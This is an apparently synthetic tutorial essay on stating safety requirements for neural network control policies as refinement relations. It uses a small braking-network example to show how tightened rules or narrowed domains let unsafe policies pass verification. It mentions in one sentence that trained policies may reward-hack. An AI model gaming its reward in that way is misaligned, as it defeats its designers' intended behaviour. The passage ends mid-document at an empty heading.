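# Specifying Safety Requirements for Neural Network Policies by Refinement

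## Neural network policies and specifications: the background

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes next. In a robot or a self-driving vehicle, the policy is now often a neural network, a long formula whose constants are set by training rather than by a programmer. Refinement is an older idea from the theory of programming. A program refines its specification when it gives an acceptable result on every input the specification covers. Such a program is correct however it was produced, so refinement is a natural candidate for stating what a trained policy must do to count as safe.

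Proving that a neural network policy is safe requires a precise statement of what "safe" means. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a guarantee from three components: a safety specification, which mathematically describes acceptable effects; a world model, which describes how the system's actions change its surroundings; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For example, to prove that a system never acts in a way that may plausibly harm a person, someone must first define harm and causation and supply a model of which actions lead to harm.

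Testing alone gives only limited assurance. If a car drives a million miles and its test driver never has to step in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the conditions of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this estimate may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the order of work used in safety engineering: specify what the system should do, design a system that meets the specification, then verify that it does. A mistake in the specification therefore carries through to both the design and the verification.

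### Networks and policies

A feedforward network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a table of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function f. Given an input x, the layer computes f(Ax + b). Each row of A holds the weights of one neuron, which multiplies each input by its weight, sums the products, adds its bias and applies f. A very common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If f were linear, the whole stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

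Training adjusts the weights and biases. Once training stops, they are constants, and the whole network is mathematically a single function from lists of n real numbers to lists of m real numbers. Albarghouthi (2021) also treats it this way in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*.

Someone can know all of a neural network's constants and still not know what the function does. Bollig compares two small networks, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The first has only the weights 1, −1 and 0, and it computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms add up to x₂, so the result is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It appears to approximate the maximum, but three samples do not show how large its error gets or where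 it is largest, and a network of useful size has vastly more weights.

When a network serves as a policy, its inputs encode the state of the system (distances, speeds, camera pixels) and its outputs encode an action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists the usual forms of output: a value for each possible action, a probability for each, or a control command such as a speed. If the network outputs values, a further rule selects an action, typically the one with the best value.

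People who train policies specify the behaviour they want indirectly, by writing a reward function that scores behaviour or by collecting demonstrations for the policy to imitate. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) find both methods inadequate for robots that work near people, such as household assistants or vehicle controllers. A policy may collect reward in ways the designer never intended (reward hacking), or it may overfit the demonstrations. A reward also expresses only a preference, so a bad action can still score well overall if enough reward follows, whereas a safety requirement must be able to rule that action out.

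### Requirements as preconditions, postconditions and relations

The standard form for such a requirement comes from program verification. Albarghouthi phrases it as a sentence with two blanks: for any input that ___, the network produces an output that ___. The first blank holds the precondition and the second holds the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but leads to an output that violates the postcondition, and one counterexample is enough to refute the requirement. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes this in symbols: a specification is a pair (Φ, Ψ), and the verification problem is to determine whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ.

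In their survey, Marzari and colleagues give an example of a policy in which a robot reads a laser range sensor and chooses between forward, left and right, with scores y₀, y₁ and y₂. The precondition covers every sensor reading within a small distance of the reading for "obstacle directly ahead", to allow for sensor noise. The postcondition is max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, so that forward never has the highest score. This postcondition describes the safe outputs, but in the survey's general definition the postcondition describes the unsafe ones, and the verifier searches for an input that produces one of them. Both conventions are in use. The older one, in which a postcondition describes acceptable outputs, is the one that fits refinement.

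Either way, the requirement concerns only inputs and outputs. Tools exchange such requirements in a common language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adopts the principle that a query should constrain the mathematical function a network represents, not the internals of the model file. Two networks that compute the same function therefore either both meet a requirement or both fail it, even if their weights are quite different.

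A more general way to write the requirement is to list, in principle, every acceptable combination of input and output. A specification is then a relation R, the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable output for x. The domain of R, written dom(R), is the set of inputs for which R allows at least one output. *Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) uses the specification s² ≤ s′ ≤ s³ on the natural numbers, where s is the value before the program runs and s′ the value after. For the input 2, it allows any output from 4 to 8. A program that squares its input satisfies this specification, as does one that cubes it. A specification leaves the choice among acceptable outputs to whoever builds the program or to the process that trains it.

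A program is also a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and the program's result for that input. Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, use one concept for programs and specifications, arguing that what looks like a program to one engineer is a specification to the engineer working at the next level down. Because both are sets of pairs, we can compare them using elementary set theory.

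A precondition Φ and a postcondition Ψ can be converted into a relation R that contains (x, y) whenever Φ(x) and Ψ(y) both hold. A relation can also let the acceptable outputs vary with the input, which a fixed pair of conditions cannot. The conversion loses information when an input meets the precondition but no output meets the postcondition, because that input has no pair in R and is therefore missing from dom(R). Meyer and Weber keep the precondition as a separate set partly for this reason. They give the example of a square root whose precondition allows all real numbers. Negative numbers are then legal inputs with no acceptable output, and Meyer and Weber want a definition that counts this as a bug.

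### A braking policy small enough to check by hand

Suppose a road consists of cells, and a vehicle has d free cells in front of it, where d is a whole number from 0 to 5. In one time step the vehicle moves v cells, with v from 0 to 3. It must not move further than the free road allows, so the safety rule is v ≤ d. As a relation,

R = {(d, v) : v ≤ d}.

R contains 18 of the 24 combinations of d and v. Its domain is the whole set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, because standing still is acceptable at every distance.

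The policy is a network with two hidden neurons:

N(d) = 1 + ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3).

Both hidden neurons have weight 1, and their biases are −1 and −3. The output layer multiplies their outputs by 1 and −1, adds a bias of 1, and has no activation function. The weights are round numbers rather than trained values so that a reader can follow every step.

| Free cells d | ReLU(d − 1) | ReLU(d − 3) | Speed N(d) | Speeds that R allows | Within the rule? |
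|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | yes |

From one free cell to three, the speed equals the distance. Beyond three, the second neuron cancels any further increase. Below one, both neurons output zero, so the output bias alone moves the vehicle forward one cell, even when no cell is free. The policy breaks the rule only at d = 0.

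Handling five inputs out of six correctly is a poor score for brakes, because the policy fails when the obstacle is touching the bumper. How often that happens depends on the traffic and on the policy's earlier actions, and the table includes neither.

The domain matters as much as the rule. N is a formula on real numbers, so it returns a speed of 1 for d = −7 and 2.5 for d = 2.5, but R covers only six whole numbers and places no requirement on other inputs. Changing the rule can also change the domain. Suppose an engineer tightens the rule to v < d so that there is always a cell to spare. No speed from 0 to 3 is then acceptable at d = 0, so 0 drops out of the domain, and the stricter-looking rule no longer covers the one case in which the vehicle hits something.

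The rule v ≤ d is a precise version of the everyday phrase "maintain a safe distance". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this phrase becomes precise only once someone makes the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment explicit. Here the assumptions are that the obstacle stands still during the step, that the sensor counts cells correctly and that the vehicle moves exactly as far as the policy commands. These assumptions serve as a world model and are built into the inequality.

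### Why the requirements are usually partial

A policy that outputs v = 0 at every distance satisfies R, even though the vehicle never moves. R is a partial requirement because it excludes some unacceptable outputs but does not define good driving.

Program verification began with a more ambitious aim. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine always terminates and produces the factorial of its input, which is a complete description of what the routine is for. Albarghouthi calls this functional correctness and considers it unrealistic for deep learning, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat or a correct translation from English to Hindi. Bollig similarly argues that if we could write down when an image shows a dog, we would probably not need the network.

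*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) calls a full specification for images and text "often impractical—if not impossible" and reports that most work has gone into local robustness instead. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x. One can state this property for any classifier without knowing the right answer, but for the same reason the property doesn't ensure that the answer is right. A network that misreads a stop sign and every slightly altered copy in the same way is still locally robust at that input.

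Safety requirements are easier to specify for controllers than for image classifiers, because an engineer can often name actions that are wrong in a given situation without knowing the best one. One of Albarghouthi's examples is "If there is an obstacle to the right, do not go right." Another concerns a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which scores each possible manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. The score for carrying on as before must be below 1,500 if an intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60. This requirement is precise enough for a machine to check, but it covers only one corner of the input space and does not guarantee that carrying on as before has the lowest score.

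Finding such numbers takes a domain expert, who may still miss cases. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think specification is harder than verification. A vehicle's stopping rule can be stated formally, though some requirements cannot. Once someone has written down R and dom(R), two questions remain.

One question is what the refinement test requires of a policy: how the test treats inputs outside the domain, how it handles a program that might give several outputs, and when it reduces to checking that the policy behaves acceptably on every input in dom(R). The other is whether neural networks meet the test's assumptions. The test was developed for programs that stay the same from one run to the next, but a deployed policy may choose actions at random, have memory or keep learning. Continued learning was an early concern. In *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*,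 Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) proposed a separate framework for systems that learn in use, with preliminary results on neural networks, because such systems break the assumptions behind traditional testing and proof.

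## Refinement: when one specification or program can stand in for another

Oliveira and Rodrigues, in *Pointfree Factorization of Operation Refinement*, introduce refinement with the example of replacing a failed hardware component when no identical part is in stock. A substitute is safe if it works wherever the old part worked and, in those situations, does only what the old part might have done. Where the old part would have failed, the substitute may do anything.

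Put relations in place of the parts and this becomes the definition. A specification R′ refines a specification R when two conditions hold:

- dom(R) ⊆ dom(R′), so that R′ covers every input that R covers;
- for every input in dom(R), R′ allows only outputs that R allows.

Benabdelali and colleagues call a program correct when its set of input-output pairs refines the specification. Programs and specifications are both relations, so a specification can also refine another specification, and a program can refine another program.

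The braking rule R requires v ≤ d for d from 0 to 5. Suppose an engineer adds a seventh input, "no reading", for a sensor that has dropped out, and requires v = 0 there. The engineer also caps the speed at 2 for every input. The new rule refines R because it covers all six old inputs and, at each of them, allows only speeds that R allows. Neither rule is a subset of the other, because only the new rule has a pair for "no reading" and only R has the pair (3, 3), which the cap excludes.

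Programmers usually describe refinement as weakening the precondition and strengthening the postcondition. In *Refinement*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock give a law for each. The first lets a developer replace the precondition with a weaker one, so that the program has to work in more situations. The second lets a developer replace the postcondition with one that is stronger in states that meet the original precondition. The "no reading" case is an instance of the first law, and the speed cap is an instance of the second.

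Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, give a pair of programs that shows both changes. The first program halves x if x is even and divides it by three if x is a multiple of three. If both conditions hold, it may do either, and if neither holds, it fails. The second program halves x if x is even and otherwise divides it by three, dropping any remainder. For 6, the first may return 3 or 2, while the second always returns 3. For 7, the first fails and the second returns 2. The second program refines the first. Although 2 is not a third of 7, the first program guaranteed nothing for 7, so nobody could have relied on getting a particular result.

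Oliveira and Rodrigues call the ordering a "meet of opposites" because refinement can cover more inputs, which makes a relation larger, and remove choices, which makes it smaller. If two relations have the same domain, one refines the other exactly when it is a subset of the other. Partial functions have no choices to remove, so one refines another exactly when it is a superset of the other. If two functions both have an output for every input, one refines the other only if they are equal.

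That last case applies to neural networks, which compute an output for every input. If retraining changes a single output, neither the old network nor the new one refines the other, even if the change removed a fatal error. Refinement becomes informative when the specification leaves some choices or inputs open. Ranking two imperfect networks requires a different ordering, relative correctness, which compares them against one specification at a time.

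### The refinement calculus and other uses of the word

The ordering comes from attempts to derive programs from their specifications instead of checking them afterwards. Edsger Dijkstra had described a program by its weakest precondition, which, for a given condition on the final state, is the set of starting states from which the program is certain to finish with that condition true. According to Morgan and colleagues, Ralph-Johan Back was the first to extend Dijkstra's programming language with specifications, and Joe Morris and the Oxford group developed closely related versions.

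In the Oxford version, a developer writes a precondition and a postcondition, [pre, post], where code will later go. This already counts as a program, though no computer can run it yet, and the developer replaces such pieces step by step until everything runs. Morgan and colleagues compare the process to solving an equation. The solution x = (1 + √5)/2 implies the equation x² − x − 1 = 0, but the converse fails because the equation has a second solution.

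The exact definition of refinement varies from one calculus to another (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016, *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements*). Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, explains that it depends on which kind of property the designer of the ordering decides matters. An implementation refines a specification if it has every good property of that kind that the specification has.

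Properties of any other kind can get lost on the way. Morgan's example is a secret that can take two values. Under the ordinary definition, a program in which the secret can take only one value is a valid refinement, because it merely removes a choice, but then there is no secret left. A requirement that a security robot patrol unpredictably would suffer the same fate, since a robot that always takes the same permitted route refines the specification. (Requirements about probabilities need a version of refinement of their own.)

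Two other concepts in software verification are also called refinement, but neither is the ordering defined above. In abstraction refinement, a verifier starts with a simplified model of the system, finds an apparent violation that the real system cannot produce, and adds detail to the model to exclude it. The program itself does not change. A refinement type is a data type with a condition attached, such as "integers greater than zero", which a compiler or checker enforces.

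Data refinement is more closely related. Cavalcanti and colleagues describe a specification that adds an element to a set and an implementation that appends it to a list. The two laws don't apply directly, because the specification uses sets and the implementation uses lists. The developer must first supply a relation between them, which in this case is that the set consists of the elements in the list. Applying a braking rule stated in metres of free road to a network that reads camera pixels also requires such a relation, and it is much harder to write down.

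### Why transitivity matters

Refinement is transitive, meaning that if R′ refines R and R″ refines R′, then R″ refines R. This holds because dom(R) lies inside dom(R′), which lies inside dom(R″), and for any input in dom(R), R′ allows every output that R″ allows, and R allows every output that R′ allows. Morgan illustrates the benefit with a program that is refined today, tomorrow and the day after, and by the weekend is still a refinement of the original.

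Safety requirements usually go through several versions. A manufacturer turns a sentence in a regulation into an engineering rule with some margin added, and that rule becomes the property that a verifier checks on the network. No one consults the regulation at this last stage, so a proof of the property is evidence of compliance only if every earlier step was a refinement.

For the brakes, the engineering rule T is v ≤ max(d − 1, 0), which keeps one cell spare whenever there is a free cell and requires the vehicle to stand still when there is none. T has the same domain as R and allows fewer speeds, so T refines R. The network K(d) = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 4) has two hidden neurons. For d from 0 to 5, its speeds are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, all of which T allows, so K refines T. By transitivity, K also refines R, so it needs no separate check against R.

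A second property, monotonicity, matters because a policy is only one part of a larger control program. Monotonicity means that if a developer refines one component, the new version of the whole program refines the old one. Morgan and colleagues prove this for the constructs of their language. Cavalcanti and colleagues warn that it fails for certain constructs in some languages, such as private attributes in object-oriented programs.

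### A stricter rule that is not a refinement

Suppose the engineer writes the one-cell margin more simply, as the rule R₂ given by v ≤ d − 1. On whole numbers, this is the same as v < d, the earlier braking rule whose domain omits d = 0. R₂ contains 14 of the 18 pairs in R and no others, so it is a subset of R and looks like a stricter version of it.

R₂ does not refine R, because dom(R₂) is only {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, so the first condition fails. R does not refine R₂ either, because at d = 1 it allows a speed of 1, which R₂ forbids.

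Diallo and colleagues give a one-line version of the definition that makes the defect easy to see. R′ refines R if combining the pairs of both and keeping only those whose input lies in both domains gives exactly R. With R₂ as R′, the result has 17 pairs and is missing (0, 0), the instruction to stand still when the road is blocked.

The network M(d) = K(d) + 3·ReLU(1 − d) exploits this omission. The extra neuron outputs 1 at d = 0 and 0 for all d ≥ 1.

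| Free cells d | R allows | R₂ allows | T allows | K(d) | M(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |

M refines R₂. It keeps a spare cell at every distance from 1 to 5, but it drives at full speed into an obstacle directly in front of it. A verifier that checks M against R₂ will correctly report success. The engineer made the mistake earlier, by replacing R with a subset of R and assuming that the subset was a refinement. Because it was not, we cannot use transitivity to conclude that M refines R. T differs from R₂ only in the pair (0, 0), and M does not refine T.

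### States in which no action is safe

The same thing can happen to any safety rule. If a rule forbids every action in some state, that state is no longer in the rule's domain, and refinement requires nothing of the policy there. Forbidding more actions in a state therefore tightens the requirement until no permitted actions are left, at which point the requirement no longer applies. As a rule becomes stricter, the first states to leave its domain are those where the policy has the fewest permitted actions, such as when a vehicle is already too close to stop.

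The refinement calculus handles such a state differently, because a developer writes the precondition separately. Morgan and colleagues call a specification feasible if, in every state that meets the precondition, some outcome meets the postcondition. For example, the precondition "true" requires the policy to handle every distance d from 0 to 5. If the postcondition is v ≤ d − 1, with v from 0 to 3 as before, the specification is infeasible because no speed meets the postcondition at d = 0.

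No runnable program refines an infeasible specification. The specification's weakest precondition for "false" describes the starting states from which it guarantees a final state where "false" holds. These are the states where the precondition holds but no speed meets the postcondition, which here means d = 0. A program that refines the specification must give at least the same guarantees, so when started at d = 0 it would have to finish in a state where "false" holds, and no such state exists. Dijkstra's rule that programs cannot do this is called the law of the excluded miracle, so Morgan and colleagues call infeasible specifications miracles. They keep miracles in the calculus because, like negative numbers in arithmetic, they simplify the working even when the final answer cannot contain one.

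For a safety requirement, this is the better failure. The developer cannot finish, and Cavalcanti and colleagues treat reaching a miracle as a sign to go back and change an earlier choice. Meyer and Weber want the same outcome for their square root example, whose precondition admits negative numbers. Morgan's calculus also includes the relational convention as a shorthand. If a developer leaves out the precondition, the calculus fills in "assuming it is possible to do so", which for this rule is d ≥ 1. The two accounts agree for d ≥ 1 and differ only in whether they reveal the problem at d = 0.

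Tony Hoare and He Jifeng use a third convention in *Unifying Theories of Programming*, and it gives yet another answer. They define refinement as reverse implication, so Q refines P when every behaviour that Q exhibits is one that P permits (*Angelic Processes*, 2015). In the basic theory of relations, this means that any subset of a relation refines it. R₂ therefore refines R, and the relation "false", which permits nothing, refines every specification. Readers should check which definition a tool uses before relying on its proof of refinement for states like d = 0.

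Within the relational account, the specifier can easily catch missing inputs by listing the inputs that the policy must handle before writing the rule, and then comparing the list with dom(R). For R₂, comparing {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} with {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} shows that 0 is missing. The specifier then has to name the least bad action for each missing state, as T does by requiring the vehicle to stand still. Even in states where every action leads to harm, somebody has to decide what the vehicle should do.

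### Combining requirements

A real policy has to meet many requirements at once. Frappier's thesis, *A relational basis for program construction by parts*, builds complex specifications as joins of simpler ones, where the join of two specifications has all the functional features of both. In *A relational calculus for program construction by parts*, Frappier, Mili and Desharnais (1996) derive a partly defined program for each requirement in turn, then combine these into a single program that satisfies them all. Both works build on an ordering that Boudriga, Elloumi and Mili (1992) describe as lattice-like in *On the lattice of specifications*. Any two elements of a full lattice have a join, but two specifications sometimes do not.

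The join of R and S is the least demanding specification that refines both, and its form follows from the definition. It must cover every input that R or S covers. Where only R applies, it allows what R allows, and where only S applies, what S allows. Where both apply, it allows the outputs that both allow, and there must be at least one. The join therefore exists exactly when

dom(R ∩ S) = dom(R) ∩ dom(S).

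Oliveira and Rodrigues record this equation as the condition under which earlier work calls two relations consistent.

R and the faulty R₂ do have a join, which is T. From 1 to 5 both rules apply, and the speeds that both allow are those of R₂. At 0 only R applies, so the vehicle must stand still. The engineer's idea of a margin was sound, but it became dangerous because R₂ replaced R instead of being added to it.

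A policy that never moves satisfies R, so suppose we add the rule v ≥ 1 at all six distances to make the vehicle move. At d = 0, R allows only v = 0, while the new rule requires v ≥ 1. Both rules have d = 0 in their domains, but their intersection does not, so the condition fails. The two rules have no join, and no policy satisfies both.

Writing the two rules as one formula, 1 ≤ v ≤ d, makes this easy to miss. That formula defines the intersection, whose domain is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The original braking policy N always moves at least one cell and broke R only at d = 0, so it meets the combined formula at every input in that domain. Adding a second requirement therefore makes a failing policy pass, even though the network is unchanged.

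Limiting the second rule's domain to d ≥ 1, where it requires v ≥ 1, makes the two rules consistent. Their join requires v = 0 when d = 0 and 1 ≤ v ≤ d otherwise. N fails again, as it should, and so does the policy that never moves. A policy that drives min(d, 3) cells passes.

With more than two requirements, checking them in pairs is not enough. If at d = 3 one rule allows speeds 1 and 2, another allows 2 and 3, and a third allows 1 and 3, then each pair of rules has a speed in common, but no speed satisfies all three.

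The order in which requirements are refined also matters. Standing still at every distance is a valid refinement of v ≤ d, but a team that settles on it first can no longer satisfy the rule about moving. Diallo and colleagues make a similar complaint about stepwise refinement in general. Their example specification requires only that the final value of x be the sum of the initial values of x and y. A loop that moves y into x one unit at a time satisfies it, but also leaves y at zero. Every later refinement of that loop must also set y to zero, and the code doesn't show that the original specification never required this.

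### Safety as correctness against a weaker specification

In *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, a short paper for a workshop on verifying learning systems, Sheldon and Mili (2004) use the refinement ordering to sort out what different kinds of evidence establish. They argue that many apparently different properties are all correctness with respect to different specifications. Safety, on this view, is correctness with respect to a safety property, a minimal condition that the program should meet even if it is otherwise wrong. R is a minimal condition of this kind, and a full account of good driving would require more.

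Sheldon and Mili rank the specifications from most to least refined. The right-hand column shows the ranking applied to the brakes, for a tester who can set up only four of the six distances.

| Specification | Meaning | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected function | What the program should compute, going by how it is written | N(d) |
| Requirements specification | What the program was written to satisfy | v = min(d, 3) |
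| Safety property | Minimal condition, even for an incorrect program | v ≤ d |
| Test oracle | What a test checks | v ≤ d at d = 0, 1, 3, 5 |
| Sub-test oracle | The oracle on the inputs where the run succeeded | v ≤ d at d = 1, 3, 5 |

From the requirements specification down, each entry in the example refines the one below it. The top step holds only if the program is already correct. N's own function does not refine the requirement, since N(0) = 1. For a network, this step is mostly uninformative because nobody wrote the weights to compute a particular function. Proving that a network computes what its formula computes does not show that the formula is any good.

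The bottom of the table is more useful. If N passes tests at 1, 3 and 5, it is certainly correct for those three inputs, provided that the test conditions are at least as demanding as real use. The conclusion that a program is correct for the whole oracle is only probable, and for N it would be false. That conclusion depends on the test data being representative, which Sheldon and Mili call "usually a doubtful proposition".

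They write all such results in one form:

P(S ⊒ R | A) = p.

S is the program, ⊒ means "refines", A is the assumption behind the method, and p is the probability that the claim is true. A proof has p = 1, at least in principle, if the operating environment behaves as the proof assumes. Writing A down is useful because a proof and a test of the same policy often rest on different assumptions.

The probability p can express someone's confidence that a network refines R, or the share of networks that satisfy R when the same training procedure runs many times from different random starting weights. It cannot be a success rate over inputs, because a fixed network either refines R or does not. N handles five of six inputs correctly but does not refine R. Sheldon and Mili also express reliability in this form, as the probability of correct behavior over a period of use. That probability depends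 on how often each input occurs, so it is distinct from the probability that the program refines R.

Sheldon and Mili give a product rule to illustrate how results might combine. The probability that S refines the join of R₁ and R₂ is the probability that it refines R₁ times the probability that it refines R₂, provided, as they state, that the two events are statistically independent. If S refines each requirement with probability 0.9, the rule gives 0.81 for the join.

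Suppose 100 training runs produce 100 networks, of which 90 meet R₁ and 90 meet R₂. If the same ten networks fail both requirements, 90 meet both, but if no network fails both, only 80 meet both. Without assuming independence, the probability of meeting both can therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9.

Independence is hard to defend for two requirements on one network, because both depend on the same weights and training data. A common cause of failure, such as a badly calibrated sensor in the training data, moves the figure towards 0.9. Requirements that trade off against each other move it towards 0.8, because few policies are likely to break both. For example, reckless policies break v ≤ d, while timid ones break the rule about moving.

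For two requirements, the product exceeds the worst case by only (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is 0.01 here. The gap can be much larger for longer lists. Ten requirements at 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35, but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9. At 0.99 each, the product is about 0.904 and the true probability is between 0.90 and 0.99. For a long list, it is safer to add up the failure probabilities and subtract the total from 1, which gives a lower bound (if the result is positive) without assuming independence.

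The rule also requires the join to exist. No policy satisfies both v ≤ d and v ≥ 1 at all six distances, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A team that assigned 0.9 to each and multiplied would report a 0.81 probability of satisfying both, when the correct probability is 0.

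## Domain coverage: safe on every input the requirement names

For a deterministic policy, which gives at most one output for each input, a single equation replaces the two conditions of refinement:

dom(R ∩ P) = dom(R).

R ∩ P contains the input-output pairs that the specification R and the policy P have in common. Its domain is the competence domain of P, the set of inputs on which P can give an output that R allows. The domain-coverage criterion, dom(R ∩ P) = dom(R), holds when the competence domain includes every input that R covers. In *Semantic Coverage*, Al Blwi, Ayad and colleagues credit the criterion to Harlan Mills and colleagues, who published it in 1986.

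Every pair in R ∩ P is also in R, so the competence domain cannot extend beyond dom(R). The criterion therefore holds as long as the competence domain contains every input in dom(R).

### Why the criterion is equivalent to refinement

Suppose P refines R, and let x be any input in dom(R). Then P gives some output y for x, and R allows y. The pair (x, y) belongs to both relations, so x is in the competence domain. Since x was arbitrary, the criterion holds. This direction does not require P to be deterministic.

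For the converse, suppose that the criterion holds, and again take any x in dom(R). Then x is in the competence domain, so P can give some output y for x that R allows. P therefore has an output for x, which is one of the two conditions. Since P is deterministic, y is its only output for x, so R allows everything P can do at x, which is the other condition. AlBlwi, Marsit and colleagues (2024) give a similar derivation in *Subsumption, Correctness and Relative Correctness* and mark the same step "since P is deterministic".

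Without that step, neither the proof nor the result holds. Let W be a braking policy that drives min(d, 3) cells, except that with one free cell it may drive either 1 or 2. The pair (1, 1) is in both R and W, so d = 1 is in the competence domain along with the other five distances, and W passes the coverage test. But W can also drive two cells when only one is free, so it does not refine R. The relation includes W's possible moves but not their frequencies, so W would still pass the coverage test if it crashed 99 times out of 100 at that distance.

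The restriction to deterministic programs is easy to overlook because the literature does not always state it. Benabdelali and colleagues include it when they give the criterion, but Diallo and colleagues do not. In an example later in their paper, the specification allows 0, 1 or 2 for the input 1, and a non-deterministic program may return 2 or 3. The input still counts as part of the program's competence domain, even though the program can return 3, which is forbidden. For a non-deterministic program, the safe course is to check refinement directly, by looking for any input in dom(R) where the program can give a forbidden output or none at all. A network's formula gives one output per input, but a deployed policy may give several, for instance if it samples its actions.

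The criterion also rejects a policy that gives no output on a required input. A controller that freezes at d = 0 and brakes correctly elsewhere fails, because 0 is missing from its competence domain. It would pass under partial correctness, a weaker standard that requires only dom(R ∩ P) = dom(R) ∩ dom(P) and so ignores inputs on which the program never finishes. As AlBlwi and colleagues point out, the choice of standard determines whether a tester records a freeze as a failure or discards the test and tries another. Testers of a brake controller should record it as a failure.

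### The competence domain of the braking policy

On the six whole-number distances, the policy N breaks the rule only at d = 0, so

dom(R ∩ N) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

The domain of R also contains 0, so N fails the criterion. AlBlwi and colleagues call the missing inputs the detector set, because any one of them disproves correctness. Here the set is {0}. Any counterexample a verifier reports is a member of this set.

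Now let d be any real number from 0 to 5 and v any real number from 0 to 3, with the same rule v ≤ d. N commands a speed of 1 at every distance below 1, which breaks the rule, but it satisfies the rule at every distance from 1 to 5. The competence domain is therefore [1, 5]. N fails on the remaining fifth of [0, 5], whereas it failed on only one row of the whole-number table.

Testing only whole-number distances can also miss a failure completely. The policy K from the earlier example refines R on the six whole-number distances from 0 to 5. It still does if we add three neurons that contribute 4·ReLU(d) − 8·ReLU(d − 0.5) + 4·ReLU(d − 1), because their total is zero at each of those distances. But at d = 0.5, K outputs zero and the new neurons add 2, so the new network drives two cells when only half a cell is free.

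Research on neural network verification measures much the same set under other names. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) defines a network's violation rate as the share of a property's input region where the network is unsafe. For N, this rate is 20%. The method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) returns the safe regions as boxes in the input space, along with their total share. The locations matter as much as the share because two networks with the same violation rate can fail on different inputs.

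### When narrowing the domain is legitimate

Let R₁ contain only the pairs of R with d ≥ 1. Its domain is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which is exactly where N is safe, so N now satisfies the criterion with its weights unchanged.

Any deterministic policy can be made to pass in the same way, by restricting R to the policy's competence domain. A policy that always drives at full speed is safe whenever at least three cells are free, so it meets the rule "v ≤ d for d ≥ 3". A pass is therefore informative only if someone chose the domain without looking at where the policy fails.

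Narrowing is legitimate when another part of the system handles the excluded inputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the pre-processing or the wider architecture to ensure that the learned component receives only inputs from its defined input space. A vehicle could have a contact switch in the bumper that cuts the drive when no cell is free. Together, the switch and the network output 0 at d = 0 and N(d) elsewhere, which refines the original R. The network then has to satisfy only R₁, while the vehicle as a whole must still satisfy R. The switch needs its own evidence, and it should not depend on the network's distance sensor, because a single fault could then disable both.

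"That situation hardly ever occurs" is a much weaker reason for excluding a state, and for N it is false. If the obstacle stands still, N itself drives the vehicle into the excluded state. From five free cells it moves three and then two, from four it moves three and then one, and from three or fewer it uses up the free road in a single step. Once no free cells remain, it drives one cell further.

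Some limits on the domain describe what a system can reasonably handle. The ISO/IEC standard on formal methods for neural networks (2023) requires a domain to have clearly defined attributes. One of its examples is face capture, where faces must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and detection typically needs more than 70% of the face to be visible. Anyone can check an image against these limits before running the network, which isn't possible with a limit such as "images that the network classifies correctly".

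Domains also shrink by accident. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which a check supported a weaker claim than the one people drew from it, including a release gate that passed on checks it had never run. None of the assessment tools it surveys establishes that the test cases make up the domain the claim is about. A single query, command or comparison would have caught the error in seven of the nine cases. For N, the comparison is between the domain of R₁ and the list of distances the vehicle can encounter.

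### Comparing policies that are not yet correct

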